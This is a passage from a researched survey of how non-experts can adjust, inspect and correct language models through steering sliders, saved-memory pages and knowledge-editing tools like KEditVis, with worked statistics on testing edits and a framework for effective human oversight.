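Thirteen of the 16 participants used the view that highlights changed words to check what a slider had done. But users still have to decide which changes belong to "Formality" and which are accidental. This is harder when they move two sliders, because the highlighting shows only the combined effect. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also explains that adding one steering direction can distort the effect of the next. Bo and colleagues avoided this by steering one preference at a time. The TalkTuner researchers assumed that its four attributes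 are independent, so pinning two could have effects that they did not measure.

### Measured effect, felt control and ease of use

The three studies asked different questions, so their results cannot give a ranking.

| | TalkTuner | Steerable Chatbots, slider version | DimSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | GPT-4 matched 93% to 100% of answer pairs to the right settings | Correlation of 0.54 between the slider and the answers | Users' own ratings only: the text changed as expected, median 5 out of 7 |
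| Felt control | Users wanted the controls (6.00 out of 7) and reported more control | No significant difference from typing | 9 people favoured the sliders and 7 favoured typing |
| Ease of use | Five people said the buttons were simpler than prompts | No workload measure; some users found the numbers hard to interpret | Workload fell from 4.8 to 1.9 |

Only DimSteer has strong evidence that its controls save effort, and only TalkTuner and Steerable Chatbots measured the controls' effect on the model's answers independently of users' opinions. None of the studies shows that one control did all three things well.

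The drop in workload in the DimSteer study helps explain the split over how much control participants felt. Moving a slider takes little effort but can change only what the slider covers, while typing takes more work but lets the writer ask for anything, which several participants said they liked. A person can therefore find the sliders much easier and still feel more in control with a text box. The study barred typed instructions in the slider condition, which probably made this difference larger than it would be in normal use. Several participants asked for both sliders and typed instructions.

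Someone who sees an answer change after pressing a button has good reason to feel in control of it, but may not notice that the button also made the answer shorter or less accurate. TalkTuner's users discovered some of these effects because they tried settings that did not describe them. Someone who only corrected the panel's mistakes would have been less likely to find these effects.

### Why these sliders do not correct facts

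These controls adjust assumptions about the user, preferences and style, not facts about the world, but they can still change factual claims by accident. When Chen and colleagues asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that no direct flights were available. A low income might be a reason to list cheaper flights first, but it doesn't affect which flights exist. The user could undo the setting, but the dashboard offers no way to keep it and correct the claim about flights.

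Other experiments also suggest this kind of steering suits style better than knowledge. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering matched or beat written prompts for personality traits but did significantly worse at making a model play public figures, which requires facts about them. Steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones.

### Larger trials

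The three studies had 19, 14 and 16 participants, so they could easily miss moderate differences, and most participants already used AI often. Larger trials have included a wider range of people, but each tested only part of what these tools do.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, recruited 80 adults in the United States through Prolific. Each wrote standing instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half then saw a circular chart of how empathetic, honest, toxic or sycophantic the chatbot was likely to be, based on its activations at the end of the instructions. They could rewrite the instructions and look at the chart again, but they could not adjust the chart itself.

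People's estimates of what the chart would show were significantly off for 11 of 15 traits. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than it displayed. Some of this mismatch may come from errors in the chart. Its hallucination score, for example, only weakly tracked the amount of hallucination that the researchers requested in test instructions. Karny and colleagues add that the way they converted people's ratings may have exaggerated the mismatch.

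Participants who saw the chart rated it very helpful (5.98 out of 7), but they wrote about as many versions of their instructions as those who didn't (1.64 against 1.58), ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They did trust their chatbot slightly more (5.60 against 5.13), but this may be due to chance. It was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach statistical significance, and the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ between the groups. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because the chart made people more trusting without making them better at designing a chatbot.

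*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials, in which 3,534 people talked to Llama-3.1-70B steered to be more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. The researchers set the steering strength, and participants had no slider. In a separate check with 297 people, the behaviour increased steadily with steering strength, with no significant loss of coherence in the text. A carefully made steering direction can therefore behave as a slider should, at least for one social quality in a model much larger than those behind the three tools.

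People in the trials liked moderately friendly settings best, but their preferences changed with time, which is a reason to be careful with results from single sessions. In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Someone who chose a warm setting on the first day might choose differently a month later, and none of the three interface studies lasted long enough to test this.

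In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave sliders to a fairly broad group of 60 people, aged 19 to 58, with education ranging from high school to a doctorate. Almost all had used chatbots before. They adjusted eight of the chatbot's personality traits, such as vibrancy and subservience, while talking to it about stress, a nightmare or a difficult team. Participants valued being able to adjust the chatbot and reported greater trust in it, though they also saw it as more humanlike.

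These sliders changed the prompt, not the model's activations. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, so the software wrote the slider values into the prompt with every message, along with a description of what each level meant. To a user, such a slider looks the same as one that steers activations, so the appeal of sliders is little evidence for giving people access to a model's internal state. A company could add prompt-based sliders to a hosted chatbot without exposing the model's internals.

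## Editing a chatbot's saved notes instead of the model

Prompt-based sliders change the text that a model receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already let ordinary users do the same through a settings page, where they can read, correct and delete notes that the chatbot has saved about them. People can also correct a document that a model uses to answer questions. Neither kind of edit requires training in machine learning or changes the model's weights.

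### How a note gets into a conversation

A nurse who tells a chatbot that she works at Northfield Hospital can ask it to remember this, but the chatbot saves most notes without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 notes from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Only 4% of the notes followed a message asking ChatGPT to save something. The researchers identified these requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", which could miss some, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar figure, 4.64% of 7,051 updates.

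Most of the notes were accurate. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each note with the user's own messages and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased there, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Another asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, probably a fictional character, and ChatGPT saved the invented job as a change of occupation.

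Some of the unsupported notes may be correct because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not receive. Still, people with saved notes had about 32 on average, so a 9% rate would mean about three notes worth checking per person.

In June 2026, after Dash and colleagues published their results, OpenAI launched a memory system that writes memories from past chats in the background, a process it calls dreaming. The older saved memories often went stale, could contradict one another and relied on users to update them, according to the technology site Thurrott. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, so they are available in the next conversation.

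A note has no effect until software puts it into the model's input. When the nurse asks for help with a cover letter, the software can add "works at Northfield Hospital" to her request, and the model processes both. It doesn't do this every time, because ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories, and not just past chats, for anything ChatGPT should always take into account.

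Documents reach a model in much the same way. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages that match the question and adds the best ones to the model's input. Claude uses this method to search past chats, and a business can use it to keep a chatbot's answers current. If a museum's chatbot consults a page of opening hours, an employee who corrects that page can change the answer for every visitor who asks.

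### What users can see and delete

Anthropic says everything Claude remembers about a user appears in a list of topics, which the user can open, edit or delete. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates this list to August 2026. ChatGPT's memory summary is less complete. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that it does not display individually. ChatGPT can also list the sources of personal information behind an answer, but this list may omit some of what shaped it.

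In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, Keverenge (2026) reported in November that Gemini's newer page lets people see, edit and delete what Gemini has saved. Google officially offers the page to adults in the United States on a paid plan, though it also worked in a browser on a free account elsewhere. Two weeks earlier, in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*, Oberoi (2026) described a separate, unfinished page for things users explicitly asked Gemini to save.

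| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A summary, or a list of notes in the older version | A list of topics | A summary, on accounts that have it |
| How the user corrects it | Types a correction or highlights the text to correct | Opens a topic and describes the change | Edits or deletes information on the summary page |
| What can remain after deleting a note | The original chat, files and emails, and logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days | The original chat, which Claude can search on paid plans | Past chats and data in connected apps |
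| Limits of the display | The summary and the list of sources can both be incomplete | The list of topics does not include the text of past chats | A label saying that an answer used saved information can be wrong |

The warning about Gemini's label comes from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, whose wording predates the new summary page. A wrong label may mislead anyone testing a correction by suggesting that the model used a note when it did not.

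Deleting a note often leaves the same information stored elsewhere. If the nurse wants ChatGPT to forget Northfield Hospital, OpenAI tells her to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, and to remove it from any files or connected apps. A button labelled "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. Gemini users must both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that holds the information, according to a Google help page on connected apps. Changes to data in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

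The rules can also change. When a user deletes a chat with Claude, the notes Claude made from it now remain. Under Claude's earlier memory system, which some business customers still have, deleting the chat also removed its content from memory. Someone who learned the old rule could easily think that deleting a chat had also deleted its notes.

None of these help pages describes a way to view the complete text that software assembles for a particular answer. They also don't describe a way to see the assumptions a model makes during a chat but doesn't save, such as the guesses about age and gender that TalkTuner displayed.

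### Whether people find and correct the notes

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023), an early research tool, gave users a more exact view than these products do. It showed each part of a conversation as an object on screen, and the software sent these same objects to the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Users could edit or delete an object, drag it to a new position, or have the model summarise several into one. They could also hide an object, which turned it grey and kept it from the model until they showed it again. Dragging an object into another conversation shared it with a second chatbot.

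Memory Sandbox therefore fits Shneiderman's idea of direct manipulation much more closely than today's memory pages do. To edit a topic in Claude's memory, for instance, the user types a description of the change into a prompt bar, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. But Huang and colleagues left user studies of Memory Sandbox to future work, so they offer no evidence that people could use it well.

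Later interviews suggest that people want such controls. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants wanted to view, edit and delete individual memories, and one wanted memories to expire after a set time. Another wondered whether the chatbot used all its memories by default. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) wanted to block some memories and reactivate them later, much as Memory Sandbox already allowed.

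People also have trouble with existing controls. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, surveyed 146 American adults who had wanted a chatbot to forget something, and collected 179 such incidents. Some respondents had not known that the chatbot was saving the information. Others could not find the delete button or the right entry in a long list, and some did nothing because they did not know what would work. Even after deleting something, people wondered whether it was "truly gone", which is a reasonable doubt because the same fact can be stored in many places. The survey cannot show how common these problems are, since it excluded anyone who had never wanted a chatbot to forget something.

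Xu and colleagues then had 15 people compare ordinary memory controls with the same controls plus Fence, a tool that lets users choose sensitive categories beforehand, such as health or finances. When a conversation falls into a chosen category, Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory. Participants found the controls with Fence more usable and trustworthy, and said they better understood what the system would save. They preferred setting one rule at the start to managing each note afterwards.

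This comparison covered unwanted notes, not false ones. A rule can keep health information out of memory, but it can't detect an outdated note about the nurse's employer. She still has to read the note and recognise the mistake. Interviews and remembered incidents don't show how often people catch such mistakes.

A correct note can also cause trouble if the chatbot uses it at the wrong time. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes a role-play in which an AI companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe the user's remembered fear of thunder. Editing the note would not help, because it was accurate. Deleting it would stop the interruption, but would also leave the companion without that information when the user did want comfort.

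### Correcting an employer

Suppose the nurse leaves Northfield Hospital for Eastgate Clinic. In ChatGPT, she opens the memory page, finds the sentence about her job, highlights it and types the new employer. She does not have to choose a model layer or an editing method, and she is the best person to judge whether the new sentence is true.

She can test the change by opening a new chat and asking for an email signature. If the answer names Eastgate, she can check the sources listed below it. She can also make the same request in a temporary chat with personalisation turned off. If Eastgate appears only in the first answer, the saved information is very likely the reason. The comparison takes about a minute.

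She can undo the correction just as easily by typing the old employer back in. Some versions of ChatGPT also keep a history of saved memories. The most likely problem is that ChatGPT will pick up the old employer again from another source, such as a past chat or a connected email account. That source is also readable text, so she can find the sentence and remove it there too.

### When the text contradicts the model's training

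Another advantage of the nurse's correction is that the model probably learned nothing about her in training, so no answer in the weights conflicts with the note.

Suppose, as a toy example, that training gives "Paris" a score of 4 and "Rome" a score of 1 as the Eiffel Tower's location, and a note that puts the tower in Rome adds 2 to Rome's score. Paris still leads by 4 to 3, which gives it 73% of the probability shared between the two. For the nurse's employer, training gives both "Northfield" and "Eastgate" a score of 0, so a note that adds 2 to Eastgate's score gives it 88%. But if the software also supplies an old chat that adds 2 to Northfield's score, the two employers tie. Real models do not add a fixed amount for each note, but they do combine information from the text with information from their weights.

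Supplying text usually works better than editing the model's weights in such a conflict, but it is not fully reliable. A small reasoning model in Ren and colleagues' study still missed some facts that software had added to its prompt, and an older model in Cohen and colleagues' study missed many of a new fact's consequences.

Supplied text can also lose its influence later in a conversation. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues put in system prompts often did so when they were challenged. This is useful when the text is wrong, but a user's true correction could lose its influence in the same way. These experiments used models of at most 70 billion weights, and today's leading chatbots may follow supplied text more consistently.

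### Correcting a public fact for everyone

Suppose the chatbot gives the former director's name when asked who runs Eastgate Clinic. The nurse can ask it to remember the new director's name, and it will probably then answer correctly in her own chats. A patient who asks the same question from another account will still get the old name.

She doesn't have the access she would need to correct the model's mistake about the clinic for everyone. No page lists what the model learned about the clinic, so she can't look up the mistake or check for related ones. She also can't change the weights on the company's computers or test the answers in other people's accounts. If the company changed the weights, she couldn't undo the edit.

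When ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models. But OpenAI does not describe the setting as a way to submit corrections, and the nurse could not find out whether her note had any effect. Google's privacy page for Gemini covers how people can ask Google to correct inaccurate data in Gemini's responses. Some people have a legal right to make such a request, but it still leaves the decision and the technical work to Google.

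Her most practical option is to have the clinic correct its website. A chatbot that searches the web before answering may then find the right name for any user. Anyone can read the correction, and the clinic can reverse it. But the clinic cannot make the chatbot run a search, retrieve that page or use it over another, so some answers may still name the old director. If the clinic runs its own chatbot, it has more control because it can choose which documents the chatbot uses.

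There is a strong case for giving non-experts text to edit instead of weights. They can read a note or document, change it without affecting what the model has learned about anything else, and restore the old wording. A mistake in a private note also does less harm, because it affects only one person's chats. For facts about the user, which often change and which training rarely covers, editing the weights would make little sense even if it worked perfectly.

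The main objection is that editing saved notes neither changes nor reveals what the model itself knows. The weights still encode the name of the clinic's former director, and the model can give that name again whenever the software leaves out the note. People who only want correct answers in their own chats can mostly ignore this, but a memory page is no help to someone who wants to find out what a model has learned about a company, a minority or a historical event.

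Descriptions of these pages can blur the difference between a chatbot's saved notes and what the model learned in training. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes the new summary as a way to check exactly what Gemini knows about its user. For most private people, the saved notes may cover most of it. But if a well-known politician deleted every note and past chat in her account, the model could still answer questions about her from its training.

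## Whether a non-expert can test and undo an edit

A person who corrects a chatbot's saved note can test the correction in a new chat and retype the old wording if it was wrong. Testing and undoing an edit to a model's weights is harder, because the edit may change answers the user never thinks to check. KEditVis, the visual editing tool by Chen and colleagues, therefore lets users preview an edit, compare it with alternatives and go back to an earlier version of the model.

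### Previewing an edit in KEditVis

Users start by chatting with the model to look for a wrong answer, or by browsing a diagram of related facts that the software draws from a keyword. They then enter the new fact as a subject, relation and answer. The software writes test prompts, partly with GPT-4, and users can change these or add their own. Some prompts test the edited statement, its rewordings and neighbouring facts. Others are open-ended and test whether the model still writes naturally and agrees with references such as Wikipedia.

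The user next chooses which layers to edit. One chart has a bar for each layer, and a longer bar means that the layer's feedforward step seems to contribute more to processing the fact. Another lists the five highest-scoring words at each layer. The user clicks a range of layers, and the "Recommend" button suggests narrower ranges within it. "Compare" then calculates what editing each range would do and puts the scores in a table.

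The software only previews an edit until the user applies it. The user can open any row of the table to read the model's answers, with passes in green and failures in red, and see which words differ from the unedited model's output. Applying the edit creates a new numbered version of the model, and "Revert" brings back the previous one.

The preview lets the user try several ranges of layers and choose by the results, which matters because the charts can be a poor guide. In one worked example, the user teaches the model who first won the Turing Award, a computing prize. Two layers with especially long bars gave the worst results when edited individually, while editing layers 10 to 12 together gave the best. Hase and colleagues likewise found that knowing where a fact seems to be stored barely helps in choosing where to edit it.

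### A second edit to repair the first

In the other worked example, the user told the model that Microsoft develops the iPhone. Editing layers 6 to 12 made the model repeat "Microsoft" many times, and editing only layers 6 and 7 made it write about a "windows phone". Editing layers 6 to 10 gave fairly good results, so the user applied that edit.

The score for neighbouring facts was still poor. The user read the individual answers and found that the model now named Microsoft as the maker of the iPod as well. The user wrote a second fact, that the iPod is an Apple product, and previewed it on three ranges of layers. Editing layers 6 to 8 corrected the answer about the iPod's maker. Experts who reviewed the example noticed slightly lower scores for natural writing and agreement with references, but thought the repair was worthwhile.

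The user found the mistake because the test list included a question about the iPod. That question became much less useful as a test after the second edit, which was designed to make the model answer it correctly. A right answer about the iPod does not show that the model is right about the iPad or the Mac, so each repair needs some new test questions.

KEditVis also checks for wider effects by running a large set of prompts, usually 1,000, through the model before and after an edit. It plots how far the activations moved and lists changes in the output. In the iPhone example, the activations for a few prompts about electronics and internet companies moved slightly, and the user saw no serious harm. This is a sensible way to look for general damage, but it can easily miss a narrow mistake. If an edit spoils one in every 10,000 general questions, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10%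 chance of including an affected question.

### Twelve people choosing layers

Chen and colleagues tested KEditVis with 12 people, all proficient with language models. Six were experts in knowledge editing, three had a basic understanding of it, and three had no experience with it. After an introduction to the tool and its uses, they edited facts about the iPhone's maker, US presidents and the Turing Award. The iPhone and Turing Award tasks came from the worked examples.

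Everyone completed all three tasks, trying an average of 5.8 layer ranges in each. They gave the tool a usability score of 86.25 out of 100, compared with the 59.1 that members of the public gave PatchLens. Even so, four participants said users needed some background knowledge, such as how the methods for selecting layers work.

The researchers compared the participants' final choices with three automatic baselines.

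| Task | Preset layers | Automatic choice | Best of six automatic choices | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone's maker | 0.390 | 0.610 | About the same as participants | 0.683 |
| US presidents | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.747 |

On the Turing Award task, the participants' choices matched all three baselines on the overall editing score and beat them on natural writing.

In the iPhone task, the average score and its spread are consistent with 11 people picking options that scored 0.69 and one picking an option that scored 0.61, the same as the automatic choice. The figures for US presidents are consistent with 11 choices at 0.75 and one at 0.71. Nearly everyone seems to have found an equally good option, as they would if they sorted the table and took the top row.

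Software can also choose the top row, and in the iPhone task the best of six automatic choices did as well as the participants. In the presidents task, people found a better range than any of the six, so they probably helped by deciding which ranges to try. The differences are statistically significant, so other people would probably do similarly well on the same edits, but three facts are too few to show that people would usually beat the software.

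Chen and colleagues say they used "the same testing benchmark" to compare people with baselines, but they do not mention any prompts that the participants had not already seen. If participants chose an edit because it did well on certain prompts, its score on those prompts will tend to be too high.

Suppose six layer ranges each give the right answer 70% of the time, and the user tests each range on ten prompts. If the results are independent, the best of the six will get at least nine out of ten about 62% of the time, but on new prompts it would still be right only 70% of the time. The effect is smaller when all the ranges are tested on the same prompts, because their results then tend to be correlated. The best-of-six baseline may have benefited from the same luck, so luck doesn't easily explain why people beat it in the presidents task.

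The study is therefore fair evidence that people who know language models can use previews to choose a good edit. Chen and colleagues designed the tool for practitioners, not the public, and they combine the scores of the three people without editing experience with everyone else's. The task was also guided and used ready-made prompts, so it didn't test whether a non-expert would think to ask about the iPod.

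### Earlier experiments with simpler models

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, measured how misleading a score on familiar examples can be. They asked 25 people with some machine-learning training to improve a small classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative. The software showed participants 56 words one at a time, along with the classifier's score with and without each word, and they decided whether to keep it.

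The score combined two kinds of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants saw it rise from an average of 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews that the software used for this feedback. On 2,500 other reviews it went from 0.774 to 0.763, a change that could be due to chance, so the participants had not made the classifier any better at judging new reviews.

They relied more on their own sense of whether a word was positive or negative than on the score. In a companion experiment with a simulated classifier, 100 online workers weighed the two in much the same way, though they differed more from one another. Wu and colleagues caution that these results may not apply to activities other than adding and removing words in a text classifier.

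Another experiment had a more encouraging result with people closer to the general public. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. They had 30 minutes to teach an email-like program to sort messages into hockey and baseball folders, starting from five labelled examples of each. Forty used a version that explained its predictions and let them correct the explanations. The other 37 could only put messages in the right folder.

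The explanations worked because the classifier was simple. It multiplied together the evidence from each word and the sizes of the folders. If "stanley" was four times as likely to appear in a hockey message as in other messages, each use of the word multiplied the odds of hockey by four. The interface showed these words as bars, which users could drag up or down to change a word's importance. The program then marked every message whose predicted topic had changed, and users could undo as many actions as they liked.

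| Measure | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Average number of messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Classifier's score with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Classifier's score with all the words in labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with explanations understood the classifier 52% better than those without, and they produced better classifiers when these used a short list of words. When the researchers let the classifiers use every word, the group without explanations had better ones because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. The controls may have distracted people from labelling, since three of those who had them labelled no messages.

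Kulesza and colleagues could show users every word the classifier used, and a user could read any message and tell whether it was about hockey. A language model has far too many weights to display this way, and a user may not know whether its answer is right. But marking each changed prediction would still work well for a language model. An editing tool could run the same questions through the model before and after an edit, then list the answers that changed.

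### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a user asks an edited model ten questions and gets ten right answers. If the model's true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. When n is large, the formula gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

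| Questions without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Quick estimate, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even if the model passes all ten tests, its failure rate could therefore still be as high as roughly one in four. If one of the ten answers is wrong, the upper limit rises to about 39%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to professional safety tests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73.1% chance of giving none on one widely used set of 313 prompts. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 3,000 prompts, more than the largest set the paper reviews. Reading that many answers at ten seconds each would take a person over eight hours.

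The number of tests needed depends on what the model is for. Someone using the model for a private hobby might accept a 3% failure rate on questions about the edited subject, but a pharmacy chatbot would need a much lower rate.

A model can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, but the calculation also assumes that each question has one fixed result. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small model's estimated failure rate was near zero after only a few attempts at each prompt, then rose with more attempts before settling. About 5.5% of the model's answers failed even at the setting meant to make its word choice as predictable as possible.

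*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) explains that a prompt that has not failed yet can still have a failure rate above zero. For example, a model that gets a question wrong 10% of the time has a 59% chance of answering it correctly five times in a row. KEditVis can generate several answers to an open-ended prompt after an edit, which helps a little but gives the user more to read.

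### Who would write the questions

The 3/n rule works only if the tests represent the questions people will ask. Ten slight rewordings of "Who makes the iPhone?" are closer to one test than to ten. Finding no failures on rewordings also doesn't limit the failure rate for neighbouring facts, so the user needs a separate set of questions for each kind of side effect.

The person making the edit is well suited to write some of the test questions. A nurse who corrects the name of a clinic's director, for example, knows how patients ask about the clinic and can judge the model's answers. She is less likely to guess which other facts the edit has changed.

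A language model can generate hundreds of rewordings and questions about neighbouring facts in a few minutes, but they may all be similar, and the model may not be able to supply the right answers. In the KEditVis study, all 12 participants were satisfied with the prompts the software generated, and only two made small changes. Those participants had some basis for judging the prompts, but non-experts might accept a poor list just as readily, since PatchLens users tended to overrate their own understanding.

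Nobody has to write an answer key to check whether an edit changed facts that should have stayed the same. Software can ask the model 3,000 questions before and after the edit and show only the answers that differ. If 1% change, the user has 30 to read. Some of these differences will be harmless variation between runs, which the software could reduce by asking each question several times. A library or professional body could maintain shared sets of questions on subjects such as medicine or local government, so users would only need to write the ones specific to their edit.

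The user still has to recognise which changes are wrong. Someone who sees that a model has changed its answer about an unfamiliar drug may have to ask a pharmacist whether the new answer is correct.

### Seeing what a language model has changed

Ziegler and colleagues' study of map-making tools shows that a good display can help non-experts test and undo edits, but only up to a point. Half of the 18 participants were near-novice programmers. When participants typed a request, GPT-5 could only make changes from a fixed list, such as choosing a colour scheme or a data column. The interface then showed each change in the same menus and sliders that participants used for manual edits.

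One near-novice asked GPT-5 to group election results in steps of 0.25. The map changed, and a menu now showed "Equal Interval". From this, the participant could tell that the request had only partly worked, and guessed that GPT-5 had reacted to the word "increment". Participants often could not tell from the map alone how much had changed, and they found the menus quicker to check than the program's code.

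But an expert who asked GPT-5 to colour a map by the Democrats' lead did not notice that it had used the total number of votes instead. The map looked plausible, and only someone who checked which data column GPT-5 had selected could have seen the mistake. Another participant said the time GPT-5 saved had to be weighed against the work of checking its output.

All 18 people reproduced a published map with this interface. Only nine did so with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used GPT-5 but returned whole programs as text. Copilot's programs sometimes displayed no map, and near-novices then had little idea what to ask for next.

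An edit to a language model's weights is hard to check, as Copilot's long programs are, while a change to a menu is easy to check. The software can display the numbers it changed, but it can't give a short list of everything those numbers affect. The closest equivalent to DimSteer's highlighted words is a list of changed answers, which covers only the questions in the test set.

### Undoing one edit among several

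Moving a steering slider back to zero completely undoes its effect on new text. If someone saved a copy of the weights before an edit, restoring it undoes the edit just as completely. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes in a common format, so keeping a few versions is practical. But restoring an old copy also removes every edit made since. KEditVis's "Revert" button likewise returns the whole model to the previous version.

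Removing an early edit while keeping the later ones is much harder. The toy example for ROME shows why. Let (2, 1) be the key for the iPhone and (2, 0) the key for the iPod. The first edit gives the iPhone a new value but also changes the iPod's. A second edit, calculated with the same formula, restores the iPod's value. The user then changes their mind about the iPhone, so the software subtracts exactly the numbers that the first edit added.

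| State of the weights | iPhone's value | iPod's value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| After the first edit | (0, 3) | (0.4, 1.6) |
| After both edits | (1.6, 1.4) | (2, 0) |
| After subtracting the first edit | (3.6, −0.6) | (3.6, −1.6) |

The second edit repairs the iPod but cancels four fifths of the intended change to the iPhone, because the two keys are so similar. Subtracting the first edit then leaves both products with values they have never had before, because the second edit still compensates for an error that is no longer there.

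Real keys are much longer and usually overlap less, and in the KEditVis example the iPhone edit survived the repair. The same problem can still arise, because the software calculates each edit from weights that already include the earlier ones. It is safer to restore the original weights and recalculate only the edits worth keeping. This requires a record of every edit and its settings, like the file that KnowledgeDebugger can save. The user would also have to repeat the tests, since the old results came from a different set of weights.

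None of these methods can take back answers that people received while the edit was in place. If others have downloaded the edited model, their copies also keep the edit until they install a corrected version.

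## Whether these tools give the public more oversight

Someone who downloads a model can edit it, test it and undo the edit, but this doesn't change any other copy. Tools such as KEditVis and TalkTuner can therefore work as intended without giving the public any say over the chatbots most people use. Whether these tools provide oversight depends on what their users can change, what those users know, and whether anyone has to respond to what they find.

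### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if they have all of the following:

- **Causal power:** the person can change the system or its effects in a way that matters to the risk.
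- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk and takes other people's interests into account.

How much of each is enough depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while software that ranks university applicants may only need a member of staff who can overrule a ranking and report the problem. Someone who can only watch fails the first condition, as does someone with "pseudo-options", controls that seem to do something but make no relevant difference, such as a broken stop button. A feature that is accurately labelled but has no useful effect on what a model writes would also be a pseudo-option.

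The first three conditions are also what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. By this definition, users are not morally responsible for the result of moving a slider if they could not have known what it would do, even if the provider blames them.

### A user, an auditor and a group

Sterz and colleagues wrote mainly about people assigned to supervise high-risk systems, but they say their definition fits many other roles. A nurse might correct her employer's name in her chatbot's saved notes. A tenant might check whether a city's housing chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names. Members of a public library might decide what its shared chatbot should say about a disputed event in the town's history.

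| Condition | Nurse adjusting her own chatbot | Tenant looking for faults | Library members deciding together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Over her own chats only | None, unless the city or the provider acts on her report | Only if the library carries out their decision |
| Epistemic access | Good for facts about herself | She can compare answers, but may not know what caused a difference | They know the town, but need to see how a change affects other answers |
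| Self-control | Rarely a problem, since the task is short | Hard to sustain over thousands of answers | Depends on having enough time and freedom from pressure |
| Fitting intentions | She mainly has to consider herself | Usually good, though she may want a particular result | Members may have conflicting interests |

The nurse can probably meet all four conditions if the only risk is a wrong employer in her own cover letters. The tenant is in a weaker position because ruling out even a fairly rare fault can take thousands of questions, and afterward she can only report what she found.

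A dashboard like TalkTuner's would help someone using a city's chatbot learn how it classifies her. She might see that it classifies users as low-income when a question comes with a foreign name. If she could also change that classification and watch the advice change, she would have better evidence that it affects the advice than she would get from comparing two different replies. But her controls would affect only her own session, and the city could leave the chatbot unchanged.

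### Faults that nobody had tested for

People notice harms that specialists did not look for, which is a good reason to involve the public. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to kill a third, and sentenced to 21 years, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. The story was false, although it correctly gave the number and gender of his children and his home town. A standard test of a model's knowledge would be very unlikely to include a question about him, but he could tell at once that the answer was wrong.

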